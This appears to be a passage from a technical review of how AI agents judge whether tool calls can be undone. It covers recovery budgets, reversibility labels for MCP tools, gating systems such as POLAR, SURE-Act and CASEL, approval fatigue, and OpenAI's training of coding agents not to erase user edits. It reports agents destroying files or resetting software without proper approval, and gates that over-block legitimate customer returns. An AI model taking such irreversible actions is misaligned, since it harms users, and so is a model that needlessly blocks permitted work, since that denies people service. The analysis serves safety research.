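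The score counts only lost time. In the ice example, a fall counts as 40 more steps than a safe crossing, so CoLaP should cross whenever the chance of falling is below 25%. That may be reasonable for a simulated point. For an agent that handles someone's files, the damage can far exceed the value of the unfinished task, and the score would need a separate penalty for it. The experiments also included no language-model agents, whose actions are harder to simulate than a robot arm's.

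### The cost of getting back

In the first example, the best choice depended on the fee for undoing the action. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) calculate the cost of undoing actions that have several possible outcomes. Earlier planning researchers had mainly studied whether an agent could return to its previous state at all.

Two budgets measure the cost of recovering from an action. The weak budget is the lowest cost of recovering from the action's worst outcome, assuming that each step of the recovery goes well. The strong budget is the highest cost the agent could incur under a recovery plan that is certain to work.

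In one example, each of a shopping agent's actions costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, because the agent can remove the item, or search again if it has sold out. Placing an order is harder to reverse. If the item hasn't shipped, the agent can cancel, search for the item and add it to the cart again, for a total of 3. If it has shipped, the agent must return it instead of cancelling, which raises the total to 12, so placing an order has a weak budget of 12.

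The order has no finite strong budget because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, and the agent then has to search again. If every outcome that can happen eventually does, the agent will succeed, but there is no limit on how many attempts it might need.

This worst case can exaggerate the problem. If each attempt to add the item works 80% of the time, restoring the earlier state after delivery costs 12.5 on average, barely more than the weak budget. Canonaco and colleagues don't calculate averages because their planning models contain no probabilities. Their definition also requires restoring the earlier state exactly. A customer who only wants a refund doesn't need the item back in the cart, so sending it back, at a cost of 10, would be enough.

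The researchers suggest that an agent act alone when the strong budget is small and ask a person when an action is irreversible or has no acceptable limit. They tested their calculations on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Certain way back, with a limit on the cost | 383 |
| Certain way back, but no limit found | 506 |
| Possible way back, but no certain one found | 11 |
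| Irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

A yes-or-no test would put the first two groups together. All but two of the 506 actions in the second group come from a single air travel problem. When every action costs 1, the strong budgets in the first group never exceed 2, so the agent can reverse those actions in one or two steps.

If the agent could act alone only on the first group, it would have to ask about 80% of the actions. Many of those requests would be unnecessary, because the method often misses recovery plans that need only a small budget. To keep the search manageable, it considers only plans that involve the conditions the original action required. The budgets it finds are therefore upper limits, and a wider search might lower them.

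An action that overwrites a setting without first checking its value leaves the same result whatever the setting was before, so no single recovery plan can restore every earlier state. This ruled out a guaranteed recovery plan for 693 of the 1,871 actions. This obstacle is easier to remove, because an agent that saves the old value before overwriting it may be able to put it back. The calculation also requires a complete list of the available actions and their effects, which an agent on the open web rarely has.

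## Labelling tool calls by whether they can be undone

A developer can label each tool in advance instead of calculating what each recovery would require. The harness then uses the label to determine whether the agent may act without asking. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five labels, called reversibility classes, and applies them to 536 real tools.

### Five classes

The examples below come from tools for databases and for Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files.

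| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Viewing the changes ready for the next saved version | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent puts the earlier state back | Saving a new version (a commit) | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a limited and known cost, leads to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand |
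| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes chosen for the next version | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Changing the data in a database | Never act alone |

Some learned controllers split actions into reversible and irreversible, which leaves no natural place for a refund. R2 covers such cases. The classes don't measure harm, however. Deleting the only copy of a shopping list is irreversible but trivial, and cancelling a large order by mistake may do serious damage even if it is compensable.

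To count as restorable, an action must meet three conditions:

1. A version history or a copy made beforehand contains the whole earlier state.
2. The agent already has the authority to put that state back without anyone's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A message to a customer fails the third condition. The agent may be able to delete the stored message, but the customer has still read it, so Waghmare and Sufi put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4. But when changing a record happens to notify someone, they base the class only on whether the agent can restore the record. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two cases needs clearer guidance.

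A tool that can do several things gets the class of its most serious possible effect. A rule can lower the class for a narrow, clearly harmless use, such as previewing an edit. A database request that begins with SELECT usually just reads data, but it can also call functions that change data, so beginning with SELECT isn't enough to justify R0. Any call that the software doesn't recognize gets R4.

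Ash's reset would probably be R3, because Chris had to repair the mail software by hand. The suggested policy would then have required approval. But the class doesn't determine who should approve, and Ash had asked Natalie.

### The registry and the tools' own hints

The 536 tools come from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The registry labels 333 of them R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4, so more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are labeled irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with AI assistance and present them as judgments, not as measurements of what the tools do in use.

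MCP already lets developers attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside systems. None of these covers whether an effect can be undone. Sending a message, for example, destroys nothing but can be impossible to undo. Model Context Protocol (2026) warns in a blog post that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway, so programs must not rely on hints from servers they don't trust. Many servers provide no hints at all, in which case the standard's defaults treat the tool as destructive, unsafe to repeat and able to reach outside systems.

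Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes to compare them with the registry labels. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches external systems became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. No combination of hints produces R2. The resulting class differed from the registry label for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints. It was more cautious for 85 and less cautious for 33.

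Some of these differences affect whether an agent needs approval. Twenty tools would need approval under the registry but not under the hints, and for 41 tools the reverse is true. Developers mark ten of the 20 as read-only, but the registry labels them irreversible. Nobody has established which label is right in these cases, so the counts only measure disagreement.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two undecided for lack of evidence. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools.

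| Registry label | Tools rated | Same class | More cautious | Less cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The review upheld most labels at the two ends of the scale but few in the middle. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the disagreement across the whole registry. Weighting each class by its size would raise agreement from 51% to about 74%. But the review upheld only one of the 31 R1 labels, and an agent can use R1 tools to change things without asking.

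Sufi helped write the paper, and for 139 of the tools the review consisted of approving an AI's suggestions in batches. At least one suggestion wrongly put a browser search tool in R0, although the tool can write its results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi say the match rate therefore doesn't measure accuracy or independent agreement, and doesn't prove the classes unworkable. Their software also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so passing shows only that the software follows them.

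### Why undoing is harder than it looks

An undo command can work as documented and still destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file, including cases where a colleague had edited the file after the agent. Each result was the same for all four test files.

| | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the changes |
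|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Where the method leaves the file alone, the agent's mistake also remains, and a person has to sort it out.

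A test that checks only whether the original state has returned would count the first column as a complete success. The same thing happened in SQLite, a database program. The agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but also deleted that person's row.

The registry labels a Git commit restorable, and the usual undo command reversed an ordinary one. When the project was in the middle of a merge, however, the command lost Git's record that the merge was unfinished. The command undoes the latest commit, so when a colleague had committed after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

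Changes to data in SQLite took effect immediately, so the database's rollback command could not undo them. A better method was to save the old value before the agent's change and restore it only if nobody had changed the row since. This undid the agent's change without losing later changes to other rows.

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on circumstances that no label on a tool could capture. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab and reopened it, unsaved text in a simple text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor did not come back in any of the three. A "close tab" call can therefore be harmless or lose a draft, depending on the page and the browser.

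The experimenters chose these cases to test particular labels, so the results can't be used to estimate how often undoing fails. They also made the later changes one at a time, so they didn't test simultaneous edits. Those could cause further problems, since a colleague might edit a file between the check and the restoration.

### When a correction is enough

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, start from a different problem, in which the user changes the request while the agent is working. They sort actions into four classes. "Idempotent" actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. Compensable actions include booking a ticket that the agent can cancel for a fee, and irreversible actions include settling a payment.

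They also count sending an email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate ordinary applications, also treats a mistaken notification as compensable, in this case by a cancellation message. Before a user rolls back a task, a dialog marks the steps that the system can't undo. A correction repairs most of the damage from a wrong meeting time but hardly any from a disclosed password, so a single label for an email tool will be wrong for some messages.

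Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model can't lower the cost of an action already taken. If an agent has booked a hotel and the user changes the destination, the agent must pay the cancellation fee no matter how well it plans afterwards. If it has settled a payment that conflicts with the new request, it can't fully satisfy that request. The cost falls only if developers change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel, or schedule irreversible steps late in the work.

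The proof follows from the definitions of the classes, so it would be hard to dispute, but it provides little evidence of how often such costs arise. A better model can still reduce them by asking before it books, or by postponing the booking without being told to.

When the request changes, the method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new version. It returns to the point before that action, undoes or compensates for everything after that point, and continues from there. In one run, an agent planning an indoor dinner had already sent a proposal when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. The method kept eight earlier steps, compensated for the proposal and replanned the rest.

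The table gives results for the model DeepSeek-V3 on three kinds of simulated task. Another model rated the quality of the outcome from 1 to 5.

| Response to the change | Quality | Completed steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Return to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything possible and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Continue with the new request | 2.78 | 0 |
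| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 |

Returning to the earliest conflict threw away far less work than restarting, and the difference in quality between the two could be due to chance. But the experiment suited the method, because the change always came right after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was rarely more than one step to undo. The method also used more tokens than a restart (137,000 against 117,000).

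How well the method works depends on the model, although no model can change the cost of past actions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the method scored 2.07, which was worse than restarting (2.48) and no better than ignoring the change (2.08). Zhai and colleagues suggest that the method needs an agent that can make a coherent new plan after a correction. They labelled the tools themselves, so their agents never had to deal with a wrong label.

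### Searching for a way back before acting

Labelling a tool call as reversible assumes that the agent will be able to undo it when it needs to. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for a way to undo each call that would change something before the call is made. A person first lists which tools can undo or make up for which others, and under what conditions. The program then works backwards from the proposed calls, checks the conditions against current records, and assembles a sequence of inverse actions without testing it.

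Each step of the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1.

| What can reverse the step | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool undoes it exactly | *w* |
| It can be undone while a condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for it | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing, because it uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| Nothing, because it has an effect outside the system | 0 |

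Here *w* is the list-maker's confidence in the entry, and the loss is an estimate of what compensation leaves unrepaired, such as a fee. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. With *w* = 0.9, a loss of 0.05 gives a score of 0.855 and the call goes ahead, while a loss of 0.20 gives 0.72 and POLAR blocks it.

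Only the weakest step counts, so one irreversible action is enough to block a plan, but small losses don't accumulate across steps. A plan of ten steps that each score 0.81 would pass, even though a single step at 0.79 would block it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service with six models. They attempted 150 runs for each model in each of three industries, with and without POLAR. The table shows how the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when POLAR was on.

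| Model | Airline reward without POLAR | Change, airline | Change, retail | Change, telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

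Only eight of the 18 combinations improved. The gains were largest for weak agents in the airline tasks, and the search for inverse actions may have contributed little to them. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so this version blocked nearly every change, but it still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Blocking almost all changes may help weak agents because so many of their changes are wrong.

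In retail, the calls POLAR blocked most often included returns and exchanges, which customers are entitled to request. It blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges by GPT-OSS-120B, whose retail reward fell by more than half. Under the scoring rule, even transferring a customer to a human counts as an outside effect and scores 0. The reward measures completed tasks rather than prevented harm, and nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked calls would have caused harm.

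POLAR can also ask the user for consent instead of blocking a call, but the records of that version were too incomplete for Kang and colleagues to report a comparison.

### The burden of asking

Asking lets a customer return a parcel, but every request takes someone's attention. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how many requests the five classes would cause by replaying 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Their system, which asks about anything in R2 or above, would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every write. The number of requests was identical in 1,196 of the runs, so the more detailed labels saved the user no effort.

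Under this system, a write avoids a request only if it is in R1, which covers 31 of the 203 tools in the registry that change anything. Saving a copy before an edit can move the edit into R1, but in the replay this would have removed only one request. The suggested policy also allows a budget for compensable actions, which might have removed more requests, but the replay didn't include one. The replay also couldn't show whether people would have answered the requests sensibly.

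There is good reason to doubt that people would catch a dangerous tool call when asked to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. In a more telling study, Anthropic replaced one request per session with a plainly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was explaining why it would replace most requests with an automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects.

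Independent evidence supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code, although the typical submission hadn't become smaller. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

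Reversibility labels could make approval requests clearer even if they don't reduce the number of requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems show more clearly whether an action can be undone, and that developers not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

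A harness could also ask only about irreversible calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible, far below the 21.5% of registry tools in R4. Both figures can be right, because agents may seldom use the tools that do lasting damage. At that rate, the harness would ask about one in every 125 calls, whereas the five-class system asked about more than one in five in the replay. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification of calls seen in isolation. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so agents that handle payments or customer messages would probably have to ask more often.

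## Combining success, cost and irreversible error in one score

A reversibility label shows which tool calls need care, but not whether a particular call is worth making. An agent could follow every label and still ask its user ten needless questions. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) therefore combined success, cost and irreversible error in one score and trained a small controller, SURE-Act, to predict that score before each step.

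The controller chooses among four kinds of action. The agent can ask the user, search (which changes nothing), make a change it can undo, or make one it can't. A separate language model, which the training leaves unchanged, then writes the actual question or tool call. The score for each kind of action is

score = chance of success − λ × cost − η × chance of a critical error

The cost is a sum over interactions, with a fixed amount for each type. A critical error is an irreversible action that the environment accepts without the required authorization. The weights λ and η set how much each penalty counts. All three terms cover the rest of the task, assuming the controller intervenes once and then leaves the agent alone.

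### One decision under two sets of weights

Suppose a user asks an agent to text a door code to Sam, and her contacts include two Sams. The estimates below are invented.

| Action | Success | Cost | Critical error | Score (λ = 1, η = 1) | Score (λ = 1, η = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send to the likelier Sam | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Search earlier messages | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
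| Ask which Sam | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

With equal weights the agent sends the code, and with η = 3 it asks. Searching is best only when η is between 1.5 and 1.8. Halving λ while leaving η at 1 also makes the agent ask, so a developer can get the same behavior by penalizing questions less or errors more.

Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1. A critical error then lowers the score as much as a success raises it, so at equal cost, an agent maximizing the score should accept a 10 percentage-point rise in error risk for an 11-point rise in success rate. The score also records only whether a critical error occurred, so sending a code to the wrong person lowers it as much as wiping a database.

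### Trying each action from the same point

An ordinary run shows the result of only one choice at each step, so Liu and colleagues used a simulated phone assistant that Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) describe in *ToolSandbox*. It has 34 tools and 1,032 scenarios, such as sending a message while the phone's cellular service is off. Because the phone is simulated, a program can copy it in the middle of a task:

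1. Save the state of the phone and the conversation at a decision point.
2. Make one copy for each kind of action the agent could take there.
3. In each copy, force the agent to take that kind of action for one turn, by hiding the other tools.
4. Lift the restriction and let the agent finish the task in its own way.
5. Record whether it succeeded, what the interaction cost, and whether it made a critical error.

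This produced 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points. Only 218 of them began with an irreversible action, because that option was often unavailable.

Critical errors followed 4.3% of forced questions, 4.8% of searches, 3.4% of reversible changes and 3.7% of irreversible ones. The rates are probably this close because the forced turn is short and the agent can make its mistake later in any of the copies. At these rates, the whole dataset contains only about 130 critical errors, around eight of them after a forced irreversible action, which is very little data for learning when a commitment is dangerous.

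### Learning the order as well as the numbers

SURE-Act is a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads the last twelve turns and a candidate action, then predicts the three outcomes. To choose well, it only has to rank the actions correctly. Suppose searching turned out to be worth 0.70 and asking 0.65. Predicting 0.60 for searching and 0.62 for asking is more accurate than predicting 0.50 and 0.45, but it ranks the worse action first. Training on accuracy alone would still score those predictions above the second pair, which ranks the actions correctly.

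Liu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each pair of actions at the same decision point:

ranking penalty = max(0, actual gap − predicted gap)

where each gap is the score of the action that did better minus the score of the other. The first pair of predictions gets a penalty of 0.05 − (−0.02) = 0.07, and the second gets none. Across 330 ways of dividing the tasks into training and test sets, this addition raised the average score of the chosen actions by 0.031. Predicting the three outcomes separately, instead of one combined score, added another 0.008 in a separate comparison.

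### Results with three agents

For complete tasks, Liu and colleagues used ToolSandbox's score, which runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the agent reaches a set of milestones and drops to 0 if the agent causes any event on a forbidden list. The table shows the change relative to the unaided agent on 89 groups of related tasks that were new to the controller.

| Agent | Change with SURE-Act | 95% interval | Change if the controller never steps back |
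|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.058 | −0.006 to +0.130 | −0.162 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.022 | −0.021 to +0.066 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.025 | – | – |

All three averages are positive, but the first two intervals include zero, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds of task. Critical errors also became slightly more common, by 0.004 to 0.022 per run in the three evaluations with figures. That is a poor result for a score with a term meant to prevent them, and Liu and colleagues say they have improved competence but not safety. But the increase may not mean more lasting damage. In Lu and colleagues' example of a forbidden event, the agent calculates a time difference without knowing the current time, which is wrong but harmless.

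SURE-Act beat a decision rule adapted from SAGE-Agent, a system that selects clarifying questions, by 0.151 and one adapted from Calibrate-Then-Act by 0.144, and neither interval includes zero. SURE-Act also lowered the interaction cost, while both adapted rules raised it. But the adapted rules intervened at every step, mostly to ask questions, and did worse than the unaided agent in nearly every comparison. SURE-Act intervened at 19% of steps. Its controller also does harm when it intervenes constantly, as the last column shows, so much of its lead may come from intervening less often.

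### Handing back control

A simple rule limits how often the controller intervenes. If it proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it withdraws before the third and the agent finishes the task alone. On the tasks used for development, the rule cut interventions from 93% of steps to 23% and changed the controller's effect on the 8-billion-parameter agent's score from a loss of 0.071 to a gain of 0.034.

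Constant intervention is risky because each outcome in the training data measures only one forced turn, followed by the agent's normal behavior. A controller that overrides turn after turn creates situations that the data never covered. On the unseen tasks, withdrawing after two identical proposals gave a gain of 0.036, withdrawing after three gave a gain of 0.023, and withdrawing after five gave a small loss.

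The evidence is weaker that the controller's judgment adds much. Liu and colleagues also tried a schedule that forced one preset kind of action about as often as SURE-Act intervened. SURE-Act did better by 0.020, and by 0.014 in a repeat, but either difference could be due to chance. In another test, they moved a missing fact from the phone to the user's memory, so the agent should have switched from searching to asking. In all 24 pairs, the controller preferred searching in both versions.

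In a similar experiment, *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) tested a small decision model that advised Claude Sonnet 5.5 on when to check its work or change approach in command-line tasks. The agent passed 73.0% of attempts on 21 tasks with or without this advice, but the advice raised the cost per attempt by 19%. Random advice at the same moments, used as a placebo, gave a pass rate of 71.4%, which was not detectably different, and added no detectable cost. When the unaided agent said it was finished, it was right 87% of the time, but the adviser estimated a 50% chance on average that the work was correct. It therefore kept requesting checks of correct work. The adviser could also have saved money by ending hopeless attempts, but it never did.

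### One recorded outcome per action

SURE-Act's training data contain one outcome for each action at each decision point. When Liu and colleagues repeated the recording with different random seeds, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. They had set the agent's temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that a temperature of zero doesn't make runs repeatable. Runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and end in different solutions.

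A single outcome is most misleading when harm is rare. Suppose skipping a check gains 0.1 in 89% of cases and loses 0.9 in the other 11%. Skipping loses 0.01 on average, so the agent should check. But skipping comes out ahead in 89% of the recorded comparisons, and Liu and colleagues use these numbers to prove that the ranking penalty would train the controller to skip. Averaging many runs of each action would help, unlike adding more decision points of the same kind, but it would take many times as many runs. An error that follows one action in a thousand would appear only about three times in a dataset of this size.

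The way a run ends can also corrupt the labels. To save time in a second test environment, Liu and colleagues cut each run short, but the environment's grader gives zero to any run that doesn't end naturally. Handing the task to a human was the only action that ended a run by itself, so the trained controllers chose it at all 6,771 test decisions. Liu and colleagues report this as a failure of their labels, which leaves open whether the method works in that environment.

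### Multiplying error by consequence

*CASEL* treats some errors as worse than others. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed it to review each tool call an agent proposes and decide how much checking the call deserves. It estimates the chance *p* that the call is wrong and the consequence *c* if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each possible response it then calculates

expected cost = share of errors that remain × *p* × *c* + λ × computing cost + μ × human effort

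and picks the lowest. The responses are to run the call, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask the user to clarify, send it to a person for approval, or abstain. Reversibility limits the choice. In the simulation, only reversible changes can go to the sandbox, and only irreversible ones with serious consequences can go to a person.

Zhang and colleagues assume that verification leaves 42% of errors, a sandbox 15% and human approval 4%. The table applies their standard costs to three calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong.

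| Call | Consequence | Run it | Verify | Sandbox | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Reversible edit | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 | – |
| Irreversible payment | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.10 | – | 0.06 |

The search goes ahead, the edit goes to the sandbox, and the payment goes to a person.

The main test simulated 20-step tasks, with 120,000 actions in each of 20 repetitions. All the rules below except the first used the same amount of computation.

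| Rule for choosing what to check | Tasks with serious harm | Tasks with no error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 32.8% | 29.5% | 0% |
| Chance of error | 14.8% | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| CASEL | 7.0% | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| Error × consequence | 5.8% | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| Consequence | 4.4% | 43.5% | 13.8% |

The fourth rule ranks calls by *p* × *c* and gives the riskiest ones the strongest check available. It prevents slightly more serious harm than CASEL, so CASEL's fuller calculation mainly saves human attention. When CASEL could only verify, serious harm rose to 15.5%, which suggests that most of its benefit comes from matching the check to the action's reversibility. Adding a limit on the total risk per task also raised serious harm, to 11.8%. Once a task had reached its limit, the system used its checks on late, low-risk actions.

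These figures depend on the assumed strength of the checks. Halving that strength tripled CASEL's rate of serious harm to 21.0%. Clarifying questions appeared only in a separate test, where they cut the rate of serious harm from 19.1% to 8.4% when some requests were ambiguous. No test used abstention.

### Charging for repeated calls

Liu, Zhao and Xu (2026), in *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use*, use a simpler score with no term for irreversible harm. At each step, the agent can answer, retrieve a document, call another tool, verify what it has, or stop. Each option gets

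score = expected gain − λ<sub>1</sub> × step cost − λ<sub>2</sub> × uncertainty − λ<sub>3</sub> × redundancy

The model itself estimates the gain and the uncertainty, and people set the weights by hand. The redundancy term lowers the score of an action that repeats or closely resembles an earlier one. The uncertainty term can affect the choice only if it differs between options, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their ranking.

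On 200 questions that require combining several facts, an ordinary agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls scored 0.266 for word overlap with the correct answers and used 547 tokens per question. The agent with the explicit score did worse on both measures, with an overlap of 0.236 and 1,294 tokens per question.

The charges did reduce the scored agent's token use. Without the redundancy charge, it used 1,793 tokens instead of 1,273 for almost the same accuracy, and without the gain estimate it used 2,717. Liu, Zhao and Xu value the score mainly because an operator can inspect and adjust it. An operator who only wanted to save tokens on questions like these would do better with the ordinary agent.

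### Who sets the weights

Zhang and colleagues suggest that an operator plot cost against harm for their own system and choose a point on the curve. This requires records of harm, which a new system doesn't have. The operator may also not be the one harmed by a mistake. In the door-code example, a company pays for the computing and may lose customers who tire of questions, but a mistake leaves a stranger with the user's code. Wang, Wang and colleagues write in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) that such a formula "encodes whose costs count and how much", and recommend that developers document and audit weights set by hand.

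Liu, Jiao and colleagues found that halving or doubling either weight changed SURE-Act's average results by less than 0.004. In their data, critical errors followed all four kinds of action at similar rates, so the error term had little influence on the choice. Weights can matter more when the risks differ. In the door-code example, the risk of error differs by nine points between sending and asking, and the choice depends on the weight.

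### Pricing a rare disaster

An average can stay small even when one possible loss is extreme. Under CASEL's standard weights, checking a call with the maximum consequence score of 1 is worthwhile only if the chance of error exceeds about 3.5%, so a call with a 1% chance of the worst possible outcome would go ahead unchecked. The scale also stops at 1, so an outcome a thousand times worse than a bad payment can't score much higher.

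The obvious response is to raise the penalty for failure. A finite penalty can produce the same behavior as a strict ban, but whether it does depends on the problem as well as the size of the penalty (*Safe Value Functions*, 2021). According to *CSPO* (2026), such penalties often have to be large or tuned to the problem, and can make an agent too cautious.

Another approach is to limit the risk directly. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) constrains the worst outcomes instead of the average over all outcomes. Wang and colleagues' system, which decides whether an agent may rely on something it remembers, lets an action proceed only if the expected loss is acceptable and the chance of serious harm is below a fixed limit. Such a limit avoids the need to put a number on how bad a disaster would be, but the agent still has to estimate a small probability, which it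 can't do from one outcome per action.

They also prove that, without the limit, the best choice can move from acting to checking and then to declining as a mistake becomes more costly. Suppose an agent is asked to send a parcel to a remembered address that has a 10% chance of being wrong. A check costs 0.1 and is right 90% of the time, and declining to send the parcel costs 1. The agent should send the parcel if a mistake would cost less than about 3, and check first if it would cost between 3 and 72. Above 72, it should decline without checking, because even if the check found no error, there would still be a 1.2% chance that the address was wrong.

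Wang and colleagues tested their system in ToolSandbox with memories that were sometimes out of date. It approved every safe action and no harmful ones, and needed a third less checking than a version that didn't adapt to each result. In a second environment, a simplified version approved only 71% of the safe actions and approved a harmful one in 7.9% of cases.

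## Training coding agents not to destroy data

AI companies mostly rely on training a model to be careful and then testing whether it is. OpenAI describes how it does this for its coding agent, Codex, in system cards, which are documents published alongside a model to report its safety tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) warns that coding agents work directly with file systems, Git and package managers. A simple request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that permanently erase work. Cleaning a folder may delete files that Git has never saved and can't restore, and resetting a branch may discard uncommitted edits.

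### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. During reinforcement learning, it therefore had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits while the agent was working. The agent earned a reward if it finished without reverting those edits.

OpenAI doesn't give the size of this reward, but the size matters. Suppose completing the task earns 1 and preserving the user's edits earns another 0.5. An agent that does both gets 1.5, one that completes the task by destroying the edits gets 1, and one that preserves the edits but fails the task gets 0.5. If preserving the edits earned more than 1, preserving them and failing the task would score higher than completing the task by destroying them.

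This reward is much narrower than a penalty on lost options, because it covers only one kind of damage, which OpenAI had already seen. It includes no estimate of whether an edit could be recovered. An agent might learn from it to take care with anything hard to replace, or might learn only to leave other people's edits alone.

### Scores over eight models

To check the training, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. A higher score is better. The scores come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

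| Model | Avoidance score | Change in method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Training with a simulated user |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | Extra prompting |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | No extra prompting |

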